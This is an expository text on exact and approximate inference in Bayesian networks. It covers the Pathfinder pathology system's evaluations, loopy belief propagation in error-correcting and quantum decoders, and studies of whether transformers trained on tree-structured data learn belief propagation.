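Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's example shows why step 2 involves a choice. A patient with shortness of breath comes to a chest clinic after a recent visit to Asia, where tuberculosis is more common. He may have tuberculosis, lung cancer or bronchitis. Smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis, and each of these can cause shortness of breath, so there is a loop. A chest X-ray can't tell tuberculosis from lung cancer, and the network represents this with a variable for "either tuberculosis or lung cancer". After step 1, smoking, lung cancer, this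 "either" variable and bronchitis form a loop of four with no link across it. In step 2, one can link lung cancer with bronchitis, or smoking with the "either" variable. Both choices keep every cluster to three variables or fewer. With the first, the tables for the six clusters have 40 entries in total, compared with 256 in the full joint table.

The largest cluster usually determines how much computation is needed, because each yes/no variable in a cluster doubles the size of its table. In larger networks, a poor choice of links can make the clusters much bigger than necessary. Shenoy notes that finding the tree with the smallest possible largest cluster is NP-complete, so programs use rules of thumb, such as always eliminating the variable that requires the smallest table next.

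Clustering often takes far less computation than conditioning. If a network consists of twenty separate loops in a row, each like the larger loop above, conditioning on one variable in each loop takes 2^20 runs, about a million, while clustering needs no cluster larger than three variables. Conditioning uses less memory, and it keeps the original variables, which makes its results easier to explain. Pearl disliked clusters partly because they hide the structure that made the network easy to understand.

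### How hard the problem can get

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof uses a puzzle like the one behind Park and Darwiche's result, in which each of many variables must be set to yes or no so that every condition on a list holds. In the network, each variable becomes a node with probability one half of being yes. Each condition becomes a node that is on exactly when the choices satisfy it, and a chain of further nodes checks that all the conditions are on. The last node in the chain has a probability above zero of being on exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly compute this probability in every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

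Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too. A fast method that always came within 0.4 of the correct probability could be used to solve the puzzle. Given that the puzzle's last node is on, the method would estimate the probability that the first variable is "yes". If the estimate is above one half, the true probability is above 0.1, so some solution has "yes" there. Otherwise, some solution has "no". Fixing that value and repeating the process for each remaining variable would solve the puzzle.

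This argument applies only when there is evidence, meaning that some values in the network have been observed. Without evidence, a program can simulate the network many times from causes to effects and count how often each value occurs. With evidence, it must discard the simulations that don't match, and if the evidence is very improbable, almost none will match. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a Princeton research group's discussion of both results, adds that some distributions are easy to sample from but hard to calculate with.

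Both results concern the worst networks and set no minimum on the computation a particular network needs. A programmer can build the clusters before the first patient arrives and calculate from their sizes how much computation it will take. Exact answers may be easy to compute for a network with a thousand variables but infeasible for one with sixty if those variables all depend on each other. Adding a few arrows can also sharply increase the computation.

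The results also give no reason to accept hypotheses rather than keep degrees of belief. Pearl showed that conditioning takes as many runs to find the most probable explanation as to find the probability of one hypothesis. He added that loops cause the same trouble in truth maintenance, logical deduction and other methods that build a global answer from local steps.

### Pathfinder

Pathologists examine lymph nodes under a microscope to find out, for example, whether a patient has a cancer or an infection. These diagnoses are difficult, and in one study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, specialists changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases in up to 65% of cases. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani describe in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) how they built Pathfinder to help with diagnosis. The project began in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California.

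Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and over 130 features, such as how much of the tissue is taken up by round structures called follicles. A pathologist enters what she sees, and the program lists the diseases by probability and recommends what to check next. In one consultation, she reports that follicles fill more than 90% of the section, lie back to back and show a certain orientation. The program suggests looking for monocytoid cells. She finds many, which leaves the early phase of AIDS as the only remaining diagnosis.

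Heckerman and colleagues also explain why a pathologist should see the probabilities and not just the top diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis, a harmless infection, and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. She could die if she has Hodgkin's disease and treatment is delayed, but starting treatment at once means chemotherapy and radiation that she probably doesn't need. The right choice depends on how she feels about those outcomes. If the program accepted mononucleosis as the diagnosis, she wouldn't know she had a choice to make.

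The network has a single node for the disease, with 63 possible values, so it assumes that a patient has exactly one disease. This suits lymph nodes because two diseases nearly always affect different nodes, or different regions of one lymph node, and a pathologist can examine each region separately. The same assumption would be wrong for Mr. Holmes's burglary and earthquake, which can happen together. The loops come from dependencies between features. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make damage to the channels between them much more likely, so the disease affects the damage both directly and through the follicles.

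### Tests of Pathfinder

Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, tested three ways of combining the same probabilities from the project's expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani:

- Simple Bayes multiplies each disease's prior by the probability of every observed feature, as if the features were independent once the disease is known.
- The odds-likelihood method updates the odds of each disease separately and then scales the results to add up to 1. It is closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors.
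- A method loosely based on the Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival to probability theory, uses MYCIN's formula for supporting rules to combine the probabilities that each feature alone would give a disease.

The odds-likelihood method understates differences between the probabilities of competing diseases. In an example adapted from Heckerman, three diseases are equally likely at first and produce each of ten observed features with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. The odds-likelihood method gives it 0.57 and the second 0.43, because each is much more probable than the average of its rivals.

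The Dempster-Shafer method has worse faults. It counts the prior again with every feature, so a disease with a prior of 0.1 and ten irrelevant features gets a score of 0.65 before scaling. It also ignores evidence against a disease, even evidence that rules it out. Heckerman admitted that he and his colleagues knew little about reasoning under uncertainty when they designed it, so its failure isn't good evidence against the theory that inspired it.

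A later study, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), compared simple Bayes with the full network, which represents how features depend on each other. In both studies, Nathwani rated each list of probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. The researchers also measured, in micromorts, how much harm each method's diagnoses would do. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. To supply the values, Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving the wrong diagnosis, then stated what risk of immediate death he would accept to escape that situation.

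| Method | Usable cases | Average rating | Same diagnosis as the expert | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988: Dempster-Shafer method | 24 | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |
| 1988: odds-likelihood | 24 | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| 1988: simple Bayes | 24 | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| 1991: simple Bayes | 53 | 7.99 | 47 | 340 |
| 1991: full network | 53 | 8.94 | 50 | 16 |

The two studies used different cases, so their losses aren't comparable. In the second study, the network's advantage in micromorts comes from a handful of cases, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The difference in ratings is more convincing, because one that large would arise by chance 0.7% of the time.

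Nathwani supplied both the probabilities and the standard for judging them, so the studies mainly measure how well each method reproduced one expert's opinion. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the true disease as the standard because non-specialists misread or miss features under the microscope, and in a separate study these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions. The network may therefore help a general pathologist less than the table suggests.

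The 1988 study also gives some support for accepting a single diagnosis. Choosing the most probable disease led to a loss of 831 micromorts, while weighing all the probabilities against the harm of each mistake led to 811, a negligible improvement. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so accepting the leading one did little harm. Heckerman warned against expecting this in other fields. The pathologist had also entered every notable feature she saw, and probabilities are likely to matter more when much of the evidence is still missing.

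Probabilities of zero caused problems. In two further cases in 1988, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method gave every disease a probability of zero. The investigator who had made up his mind had the same problem when he met a watertight alibi. Heckerman left both 1988 cases out of the results, which makes those two methods look better than they otherwise would. Nathwani had also said that a certain type of cell cluster never occurs in most diseases, but he then found small numbers of these clusters where he hadn't expected any.

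### Building the network and running it

The full network contains 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to supply only 13,736, fewer than the 16,620 for simple Bayes. He grouped diseases for which a feature is equally probable and gave one set of numbers per group. He also described the dependencies in small networks, each for telling a few similar diseases apart, and a program merged these networks. This took about 35 hours, and supplying the probabilities took 39. In five of the twelve cases where he rated the network much higher, the patient's features didn't depend on each other, but the network still did better, partly because he had found its more specific probabilities easier to judge.

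Statisticians worried about these numbers in the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper. Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent numbers in a 25-node network for diagnosing a single muscle, and warned that a program could turn unreliable inputs into precise-looking outputs. A. R. Thatcher suggested skipping the network and looking up the diagnoses of earlier patients with the same findings. That works well for a few common findings, but with ten or more, most clinics will have seen few patients with any particular combination.

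Diagnostic programs differ in how much they depend on precise numbers. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990) notes that MYCIN gave mostly the same diagnoses with its certainty factors switched off, but in Pathfinder, changing how the program combined the numbers made a large difference.

Despite its loops, Pathfinder's network was small enough for exact inference. The junction tree method was fast enough, but the disease node was in almost every cluster, which made those clusters' tables about 63 times larger. Suermondt, Cooper and Heckerman (1990), in *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System*, fixed the disease at each of its 63 values in turn and used smaller clusters for the rest. This saved time because fixing the disease split the tree into separate parts, and the program could skip any part without new evidence. The smaller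 tables alone saved nothing, since the program had to go through them 63 times. In 20 test cases, the combined method took 53% as long on average as the junction tree method alone. It took about 11% as long in nine cases and about 87% in the other eleven, where a feature fell in the one part with all the largest clusters.

Suermondt and colleagues also considered skipping diseases with very low probabilities. The program would then give a probability range for each remaining disease instead of an exact figure. If it had skipped the true disease, the ranges would become wide, which would warn the user.

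### Diagnosis networks in 2025 and 2026

By the early 1990s, pathologists were using a commercial version of Pathfinder called Intellipath. Recent medical papers still largely present Bayesian networks as promising. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly because they work when some results are missing. In its illustrative network, a patient starts with a 15% probability of sepsis. Fever and a high lactate level raise this to about 79%, and the network updates the probability again when two blood results arrive.

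This example needs neither conditioning nor clusters, because its only arrows run from sepsis to the four findings, so it makes the same assumption as simple Bayes. Fever and the two later results, a white cell count and a protein that rises with inflammation, can all go up together in patients who don't have sepsis, so the network may count much the same evidence several times.

Building the networks is still slow. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (2025) describes a tool that searches medical texts and suggests to the expert which variables and links to include. Four clinicians tried it in a trial that measured how usable it was and how much effort it took. The trial was too small to show whether the resulting networks diagnose patients better.

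Another recent network, in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, uses a large American health survey to estimate the probability that a blood test would show antibodies linked to allergies. It gives a 34-year-old man with mild hay-fever symptoms a probability of 0.47, which the paper classes as intermediate, based only on his age and sex. The network doesn't estimate whether he has an allergy, and the paper says its suggested uses in the clinic still need testing on new patients.

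## Decoding noisy messages: what happens when the rules are run on loops anyway

Conditioning and clustering both deal with the loops in a network before the messages start, and both become too slow when a network has many tangled loops. A programmer can also ignore the loops and run the message rules anyway. Pearl warned in 1986 that this could make messages circulate indefinitely. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan report in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999) that he still supported it as an approximation, and that he included an exercise on how well it works in his 1988 book. In the 1990s, engineers realised that some of the best decoders for noisy messages already worked this way.

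### Three friends in a triangle

Three friends, A, B and C, each decide whether to go to a party. Each combination of choices gets a factor of 0.9 for every pair that agrees and 0.1 for every pair that doesn't. Evidence about A alone has a likelihood of 0.6 if A goes and 0.4 if A doesn't.

If A says yes, B and C can answer in four ways. Both saying yes has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Each of the other three ways has one agreeing pair and two disagreeing pairs, so its weight is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total is 0.756. If A says no, the four weights are the mirror image and also add up to 0.756. The exact belief that A says yes is therefore

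0.6 × 0.756 / (0.6 × 0.756 + 0.4 × 0.756) = 0.600.

This is as it should be, because nobody has any evidence about B or C that could bear on A.

When the message rules run on this loop, there is only one kind of message, because the links have no arrows. A node multiplies its own evidence by everything it has received, except what came from the recipient, and passes the result through the link's table. A sends B its evidence, which gives "yes" a value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 when it arrives. B has no evidence to add, so C receives 0.564, and A receives 0.551 from C. A uses this value as if it were new evidence, although it is A's own evidence coming back. The same happens in the other direction, so A multiplies its evidence by 0.551 twice and its belief rises to 0.693. On the next trip, A sends out a strengthened value.

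| Trips around the triangle | "Yes" value A gets back from each side | BEL(A says yes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 0.752 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.764 |
| settled | 0.597 | 0.767 |

The values stop rising because each link brings a message closer to one half. A link multiplies the distance from one half by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a full trip multiplies it by 0.8³ = 0.512. The returning value m settles where one more trip leaves it unchanged:

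m = 0.5 + 0.512 × [0.6m / (0.6m + 0.4(1 − m)) − 0.5].

The solution is m = 0.597, which gives a belief of 0.6m² / (0.6m² + 0.4(1 − m)²) = 0.767. The beliefs at B and C are also too high, at 0.755 instead of 0.595.

Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, worked out how the wrong belief relates to the right one when a network has a single loop. In the triangle, the change in the message from one trip to the next ends up shrinking by a factor r of about 0.455 each time. For yes/no variables on the loop, the exact belief's distance from one half is (1 − r)/(1 + r) times that of the settled belief. Here that is 0.374 × 0.267 = 0.100, which gives 0.600 again. A node can therefore correct its own overconfidence by watching how fast its messages settle. (One of Weiss's formulas for the correction has a plus sign where there should be a minus.)

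Since the multiplier is always positive, the settled belief is on the correct side of one half, however exaggerated it is. This doesn't hold for variables that hang off the loop, because the rules count the evidence inside the loop more often than the evidence outside it when computing their beliefs. The maximising version of the rules is safer on a single loop. If its messages settle, they give the most probable combination of values, even for variables with more than two values.

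### Parity checks

A receiver who only needs to know whether each bit is 0 or 1 can put up with beliefs that are too strong, as long as they are on the correct side of one half. Suppose someone wants to send three bits, b1, b2 and b3, over a noisy radio link. The sender adds three more bits, chosen so that each of these sums is even:

- b1 + b2 + b4
- b2 + b3 + b5
- b1 + b3 + b6

Each condition is a parity check. The message 101 becomes 101110, and only 8 of the 64 possible strings of six bits pass all three checks. In a Bayesian network, each check is a node whose parents are the bits it covers. The receiver treats each check's value as observed to be even. The three message bits form a loop through the three checks, like the friends in the triangle.

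Suppose that b1 and b3 arrive faintly and the other bits arrive clearly.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | b6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of 1, from the signal alone | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of 1 after one round of messages | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

A receiver who immediately accepts the likelier value of each bit gets 000110. The first two checks fail, and flipping b2, the one bit they share, makes both pass. The receiver then decodes the message as 010, which is wrong in every bit.

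In belief propagation, each check sends each of its bits the probability that the other bits in the check have an odd sum. For b1, the first check gives 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, since b2 is probably 0 and b4 is probably 1. The third check gives 0.41, because it relies on the faint b3. Multiplying the odds from the signal and both checks raises the probability that b1 is 1 from 0.40 to 0.82. Rounding now gives 101110, which passes all three checks. If the messages continue, the probability for b1 settles at 0.985, but the exact value is 0.886.

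Engineers call the final rounding a hard decision. It is an acceptance in the sense used here, and the decoder makes it only after updating the probabilities. Unlike a pathologist making a diagnosis, the decoder can use the checks to test what it has accepted, because a string that fails a check can't be what the sender sent.

### Turbo codes and Gallager's codes

Real codes are much longer. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager published what are now called low-density parity-check codes, in which each check covers only a few of the code's many bits, along with an iterative method for decoding them. Coding theorists largely forgot both until the 1990s. In 1993, Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which came close to the Shannon limit, the highest rate for sending information reliably through a given noisy channel. Mobile phone networks have since used both kinds of code.

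A turbo code encodes the message with two fairly weak codes, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. Each code has its own decoder, which is fast because the code is weak. The decoders take turns, each passing the other its probabilities for the message bits after dividing out what the other just supplied. McEliece, MacKay and Cheng (1998), in *Turbo Decoding as an Instance of Pearl's "Belief Propagation" Algorithm*, recognised this division as Pearl's rule that a node leaves the recipient's own message out of what it sends back. They drew the code as a Bayesian network, applied Pearl's rules in a suitable order and got the turbo decoder. The same approach produced Gallager's method and the decoders for several other codes.

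The networks are full of loops, since every message bit connects to both encodings. Clustering is infeasible because the original turbo code would need a cluster of 16,384 variables. Turbo decoders don't always settle, so they usually make the hard decision after a fixed number of rounds.

The usual explanation for their success is that most loops in a long, sparse code are long, so evidence weakens before it gets back to where it started. If the triangle of friends becomes a larger ring, with the same 9-to-1 links and the same evidence about A, the belief in A settles at 0.665 with six friends, 0.623 with ten and 0.602 with twenty. The exact answer is 0.600 in each case. A decoder may also stop before the evidence has gone all the way around a loop, and until then its calculation is the same as on a tree.

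Long loops can't be the whole explanation. McEliece and colleagues pointed out that their network for turbo codes has many short loops, and doubted that these usually harm the decoding. They suspected that shuffling helps by improving the code itself. They also predicted that someone would find general theorems, perhaps unrelated to coding, explaining why the rules come close to the right answer on many networks with loops.

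### Tests on other networks

Murphy and colleagues checked whether there was something special about codes. They ran the rules on four other networks with many loops and compared the results with exact probabilities:

| Network | Number of runs that settled | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A layered network like those for analysing images, with random tables | all | 10.2 |
| Small random networks of diseases and symptoms | all | 8.7 |
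| ALARM, for monitoring patients in intensive care | all | 14.6 |
| QMR-DT, with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings | none of four cases | – |

In the first three networks, the beliefs settled close to the exact ones. Probabilities in decoding tend to be near 0 or 1, but not all of them were in these networks, so the method doesn't depend on such extreme values. In QMR-DT, the beliefs about nearly all diseases jumped back and forth between two very different values, and the exact probability didn't always lie between them.

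The oscillation came from small priors, not from the size of the network. Diseases in QMR-DT have priors of around 0.001, and when Murphy and colleagues replaced these with random numbers between 0 and 1, belief propagation settled on good answers in all four cases. When they made the priors small in the small random networks, those networks oscillated too.

An invented example shows how low priors can do this. Two diseases, each with a prior of 0.001, both cause the same three symptoms with probability 0.9, and each symptom has a leak of 0.0001. The patient has all three symptoms. Almost certainly only one of the diseases is present, and they are equally likely, so the correct probability is about 0.5 for each. In the first round, each symptom's message to one disease is computed as if the other were almost certainly absent. The symptom is then about 900 times as probable with the disease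 as without it, and both diseases rise to nearly 1. In the second round, each disease explains away the symptoms for the other, the ratio falls to 1.1, and both drop to 0.0013. In the third round both return to nearly 1, and they keep alternating. If the diseases update in turn instead of together, the beliefs settle on wrong values, with the first disease to update near 1 and the other near 0.001.

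Simple fixes for the oscillation didn't work well. Averaging the two values a belief oscillated between gave poor results, since the exact probability was seldom halfway between them. Mixing each new message with a little of the previous one made three of the four QMR-DT cases settle, but some of the beliefs were far from the exact probabilities.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that a user can run the rules for a few rounds and trust the beliefs if they settle. This is a good rule of thumb, but the triangle settles at 0.767 instead of 0.600, and the two diseases that take turns settle on much worse beliefs. The later *Loop corrections for approximate inference* also warns that the errors can be large when the loops have a strong influence.

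### What settled messages mean

Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, supplied a theorem of the kind that McEliece and colleagues had hoped for. It uses an idea from physics. Give each combination x of values an energy E(x), equal to minus the logarithm of its weight, so that likelier combinations have lower energy. For any guess b at the true distribution, the free energy is

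F(b) = Σ b(x) E(x) + Σ b(x) ln b(x).

The first sum is the average energy, and the second is the negative of the entropy, which measures how spread out b is. F is lowest when b equals the true distribution. Finding that minimum directly is infeasible in a large network, because b needs an entry for every combination of the variables' values.

In 1935 the physicist Hans Bethe introduced an approximation for magnets that avoids this. In its modern form, it keeps only the beliefs about single variables and about linked groups, and requires these to agree with each other. For links between pairs, it estimates the entropy as

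Σ H(pair) − Σ (d − 1) H(variable),

where H is the entropy of a belief and d is the number of links the variable has. Adding up the pairs counts each variable d times, so the second sum takes the extra copies out. On a tree the estimate is exact.

Yedidia and colleagues proved that, when no belief is zero, the message rules settle exactly where the slope of this approximate free energy is zero. So on a network with loops the rules still solve a well-defined problem, and the error comes from the entropy estimate. If no table contains a zero, at least one such settled state exists, but the messages may not reach it, as in the example of the two diseases that update together. Other researchers have since devised slower procedures that minimise the free energy directly and always converge.

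The estimate can be badly wrong. In a triangle from the same paper, the links between A and B and between A and C each favour agreement 4 to 1, while the link between B and C favours disagreement 4 to 1. The rules settle on a probability of 0.8 that each link is satisfied, but the exact figure is 0.65. No distribution could give 0.8 for all three links, because any assignment of values satisfies at most two of them, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, not 2.4.

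The approximate free energy can also have several low points. Suppose four variables are all linked to each other, every link favours agreement equally, and there is no evidence. By symmetry, the exact belief in each variable is 0.5. If the links favour agreement by less than 3 to 1, the rules settle at 0.5. If they favour it by more than 3 to 1, 0.5 becomes unstable, and any small change in the messages sends all four variables towards "yes" or all four towards "no". At 9 to 1, the beliefs all settle at 0.998 or all at 0.002.

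Yedidia and colleagues also showed how groups of variables can exchange messages, a compromise between ignoring loops and full clustering. Well-chosen groups can give much better answers for little extra computation, but nobody had a general method for choosing them.

### Decoders for quantum computers

Engineers now need fast decoders for quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, are easily disturbed. Reading a qubit directly would destroy the information in it, so the machine repeatedly measures parity checks on groups of qubits, and the decoder infers from the failed checks which errors have occurred. It has to keep up with a constant stream of results, and some operations must wait for its output. *High-rate qLDPC processors* (2026) assumes a new round of checks every millisecond on a neutral-atom machine, and superconducting machines run far faster.

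Quantum low-density parity-check codes need fewer physical qubits than the older surface codes, and belief propagation is the main method for decoding them. One much-studied code stores 12 protected qubits in 144 physical ones. In *Accurate qLDPC decoding under real-time constraints*, Qing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this code with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in each physical operation. Their decoder left an error in the protected information about once in two billion rounds (4.82 × 10⁻¹⁰ per round).

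Qing and colleagues tracked the messages when decoding fails and found two patterns. In some runs, a few variables stay unresolved while the average confidence of the rest keeps growing, several times as fast as in a successful run. One cause is that different errors can have the same effect on the checks, so the messages don't favor any of them, as with the tied explanations of the faulty circuit. In other runs, some beliefs oscillate weakly around one half.

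The decoder uses these patterns to stop failing runs early. It first runs 80 rounds of messages. If the result fails the checks, it starts four copies with slightly different random changes to their inputs and gives each up to 120 more rounds. When a copy shows either pattern of failure, the decoder abandons it and starts another with the remaining rounds. If all the copies fail, a different, slower method takes over. This is a more careful form of Murphy and colleagues' advice to watch whether the messages settle.

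In a simulated hardware design, part of this decoder took 173.8 nanoseconds on average, with an error probability five times higher. That time doesn't cover the full procedure that achieved the low error rate. Qing and colleagues report that Relay-BP, a rival method, averages 40 nanoseconds per round of checks.

Other groups have built decoders on programmable chips. In *A Scalable FPGA Architecture for Real-Time Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes*, Báscones, Maan and colleagues (2026) report an average of 596 nanoseconds per decoding round for the same 144-qubit code. *Real-time BP decoding of a high-rate QEC code* (2026) describes a decoder for a denser code, which encodes 174 protected qubits in 512. With an error probability of one in ten thousand and at most 30 rounds of messages, it takes 5.1 microseconds on average and 97.9 at worst. The decoder is fast enough for neutral atoms and trapped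 ions, but superconducting machines would need a custom chip.

### People who stick to an interpretation

Pearl used the four-disease example to point out that people's interpretations change less easily than those in his networks. People usually need stronger evidence to drop an interpretation than they needed to adopt it. For example, a Necker cube is a line drawing that can look like a box seen from above or from below, and once people settle on one view, they have to make an effort to see the other.

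Pearl's guess that people ignore the loops among their beliefs would explain this. Each part of the resulting interpretation fits its neighbours, even if a better interpretation exists. He compared this to a magnet, in which each atom's field helps keep its neighbours aligned.

The four linked variables behave this way. Suppose a report favours "yes" for one of them by 9 to 1, the beliefs in "yes" for all four settle near 1, and the report then turns out to be false. The exact belief returns to 0.5, but a network that continues from its existing messages stays at 0.998. If new evidence then favours "no" for the same variable by 9 to 1, the exact belief in "yes" falls to 0.10, while the network's falls only to 0.98. Evidence of 20 to 1 is enough to switch all four to "no". On a tree, old messages have no effect once the new ones have arrived, so the order of the evidence can't matter.

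Belief propagation doesn't get stuck on the ordinary triangle. It exaggerates the evidence, but the belief it computes crosses one half exactly when the exact belief does. So counting evidence repeatedly makes a reasoner overconfident, but it makes him stubborn only if the beliefs support each other strongly enough to have more than one stable state.

Apart from people forgetting the evidence, Pearl considered one other explanation, that neighbouring beliefs strengthen each other directly. Someone who suspects a fire would expect smoke, and that expectation would strengthen the suspicion as if he had seen smoke. Pearl thought this unlikely, because people would then mistake their own thoughts for evidence even in the simplest cases.

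The fisherman experiment by Jardri and colleagues tested something very close to this idea, and a model with repeated counting fitted people's answers best. The experiment's network is a chain from baskets to lake to fish. It has no loops, so a person who followed Pearl's rules would answer correctly. If the model is right, people don't fully separate outgoing messages from incoming ones when they reason, which is the fault Pearl thought unlikely.

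The experiment is weak evidence about Pearl's own guess, because participants judged each fish once, after seeing both kinds of evidence, and so had no earlier interpretation to cling to. A better test would use a problem with loops and give people the same evidence in different orders, keeping all of it in view. The order should then affect their judgments if they are passing messages around loops, but not if they cling to their first interpretation only because they forget the evidence.

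## Transformers trained on tree-structured data: whether they learn the same procedure

Engineers programmed the decoders for phones and quantum computers to pass messages. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, is not programmed to do this. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in a sequence and processes these lists in layers. In each layer, a step called attention first brings information from other positions into each list, and a second step then transforms each list separately. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that control both steps, to improve the transformer's predictions.

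The gathering step resembles a node receiving its neighbours' messages. The evidence is strongest that some choice of weights would make a transformer carry out belief propagation, weaker that training finds such weights when the data come from a tree, and weakest that language models trained on ordinary text have them.

### What training aims at

The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose that in some context the missing symbol is A 70% of the time and B otherwise. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.9 averages 0.76. A model that accepts A outright, with probability 1, gets an infinite penalty the first time the answer is B.

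Predicting the exact probabilities given the context therefore gives the lowest average penalty, as Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove in general form in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. When a tree generates the data, belief propagation computes these probabilities. The proof does not show whether a given network can compute them or whether training will lead it to do so.

### Sixteen symbols from one root

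Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, tested this on artificial sequences. Each sequence grows from a root, which is one of four symbols. A fixed table gives the probability that a symbol produces each possible pair of children, and each child produces its own pair from the same table. After four generations there are 16 symbols, and the transformer sees only those. No two different symbols can produce the same pair, so the table is enough to work out the whole tree from the final 16 symbols. There are about 4.3 billion possible final sequences. One of the main experiments used 262,144 for training, too few for memorising to work.

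Some transformers learned to name the root and others to fill in one hidden symbol. The hidden symbol remains uncertain even to someone who has the table. Each of its four candidates determines all its ancestors up to the root, so the candidate's probability is proportional to the product of that root's prior and the probabilities of the four pairs on the way down.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues could also filter the tree by cutting its upper links, so that the symbols at a chosen level each depend directly on the root, independently of one another. When the whole tree is filtered, the 16 symbols are independent once the root is known, and the simple Bayes method from Pathfinder is exact.

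Given enough data, the transformers reached the accuracy of exact belief propagation on both tasks and at every level of filtering. In a more informative test, models trained to name the root of filtered sequences had to do so for unfiltered ones. Their accuracy was below the best possible but matched that of belief propagation run with the tree for filtered sequences.

The transformers' probabilities were also close to the exact ones, although the training examples gave only the right symbol, not its probability. On sequences of random symbols, which look unlike the training data, their probabilities still agreed well with the exact ones but with more scatter. A network that ran the exact procedure would show no scatter, so the trained transformers approximate it, most closely on data like their training data.

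For the unfiltered tree, the hidden-symbol task can't distinguish Pearl's belief updating from his belief revision. Each candidate symbol has only one complete explanation, so summing over explanations gives the same number as taking the maximum. In filtered sequences, several roots can be compatible with a candidate, and a reasoner has to add their probabilities. The transformers reached the best possible accuracy there too, though matching accuracy is a weaker check than matching probabilities.

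### What happens in each layer

The transformers had four layers, one for each generation of the tree. In the transformers trained to fill in hidden symbols, positions in the early layers attended mainly to their nearest neighbours, and positions in later layers attended to wider blocks. Belief propagation combines the symbols in the same order as it moves up the tree. When the training data were fully filtered, so that they contained no blocks, attention was almost uniform.

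Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a trained transformer and tested it with probes, small separate networks trained to predict a fact from the transformer's internal numbers. The probes used the numbers at a single position to predict that position's parent, grandparent and so on. Probes on each layer did well on ancestors up to the matching generation and worse on higher ones. A probe could in principle work out the ancestors by itself, but then it should do equally well on every layer, since all the probes had the same training examples. Probes trained only on the first and last positions showed the same pattern at the other positions, with some loss of accuracy.

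The transformers learned the tree in a similar order. Early in training, their predictions were closest to those of belief propagation on the fully filtered tree. Later, they were closest to versions that included more and more of the tree, adding links between neighbouring symbols first and long-range links last.

The downward half of Pearl's method is harder to find. Filling in a hidden symbol normally takes eight steps, four up the tree and four back down, but these transformers had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that four layers can be enough if each position carries a table of 16 extra numbers on the way up. The network can then compute the same final belief as Pearl's method without sending pi messages back to the bottom row. This needs 28 numbers per position, and the trained transformers had 128.

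They offer this as one way a transformer could do it and don't claim that trained transformers work this way. Transformers with three layers learned to name the root almost as easily as those with four, so a layer for each generation isn't necessary. Training on tree data finds weights that give nearly the right probabilities, and the trained transformers appear to work up the tree as Pearl's procedure does, but nobody has traced the whole calculation.

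Another limitation is that all the sequences in the main experiments came from one table, so the transformers may have learned a method that works only for that table. Agarwal and colleagues removed this possibility on chains. Each of their sequences begins with the tables for a new random chain, which has five hidden states and five possible observations. After each observation, the exact belief about the current state is

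BEL(s) = α · P(observation | s) · Σ P(s | s′) · BEL(s′), summing over the previous states s′.

The sum is the pi message from the previous state, and the factor before it is the lambda of the new observation. A small transformer's predictions differed from the exact ones by an average total variation distance of 0.018, so it put about 2% of the probability in the wrong place. Plain networks that couldn't pass information between positions failed. Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running memory, did very well on the chains, so attention isn't the only mechanism that can learn to carry beliefs forward.

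### Weights chosen by hand

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, by the independent researcher Greg Coppola (2026), makes the most direct claim about the two methods. Its transformer has one position for each node of a graph whose links join pairs of yes/no variables. The list at each position includes the node's current belief, the table for a link, and the addresses of the node and its neighbour. One part of the attention step looks up one neighbour's belief by its address, and a second part looks up the other's. The transforming step then multiplies the odds of the two beliefs. For example, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 have odds of 4 and 0.67, which multiply to 2.67, so the new belief is 0.73.

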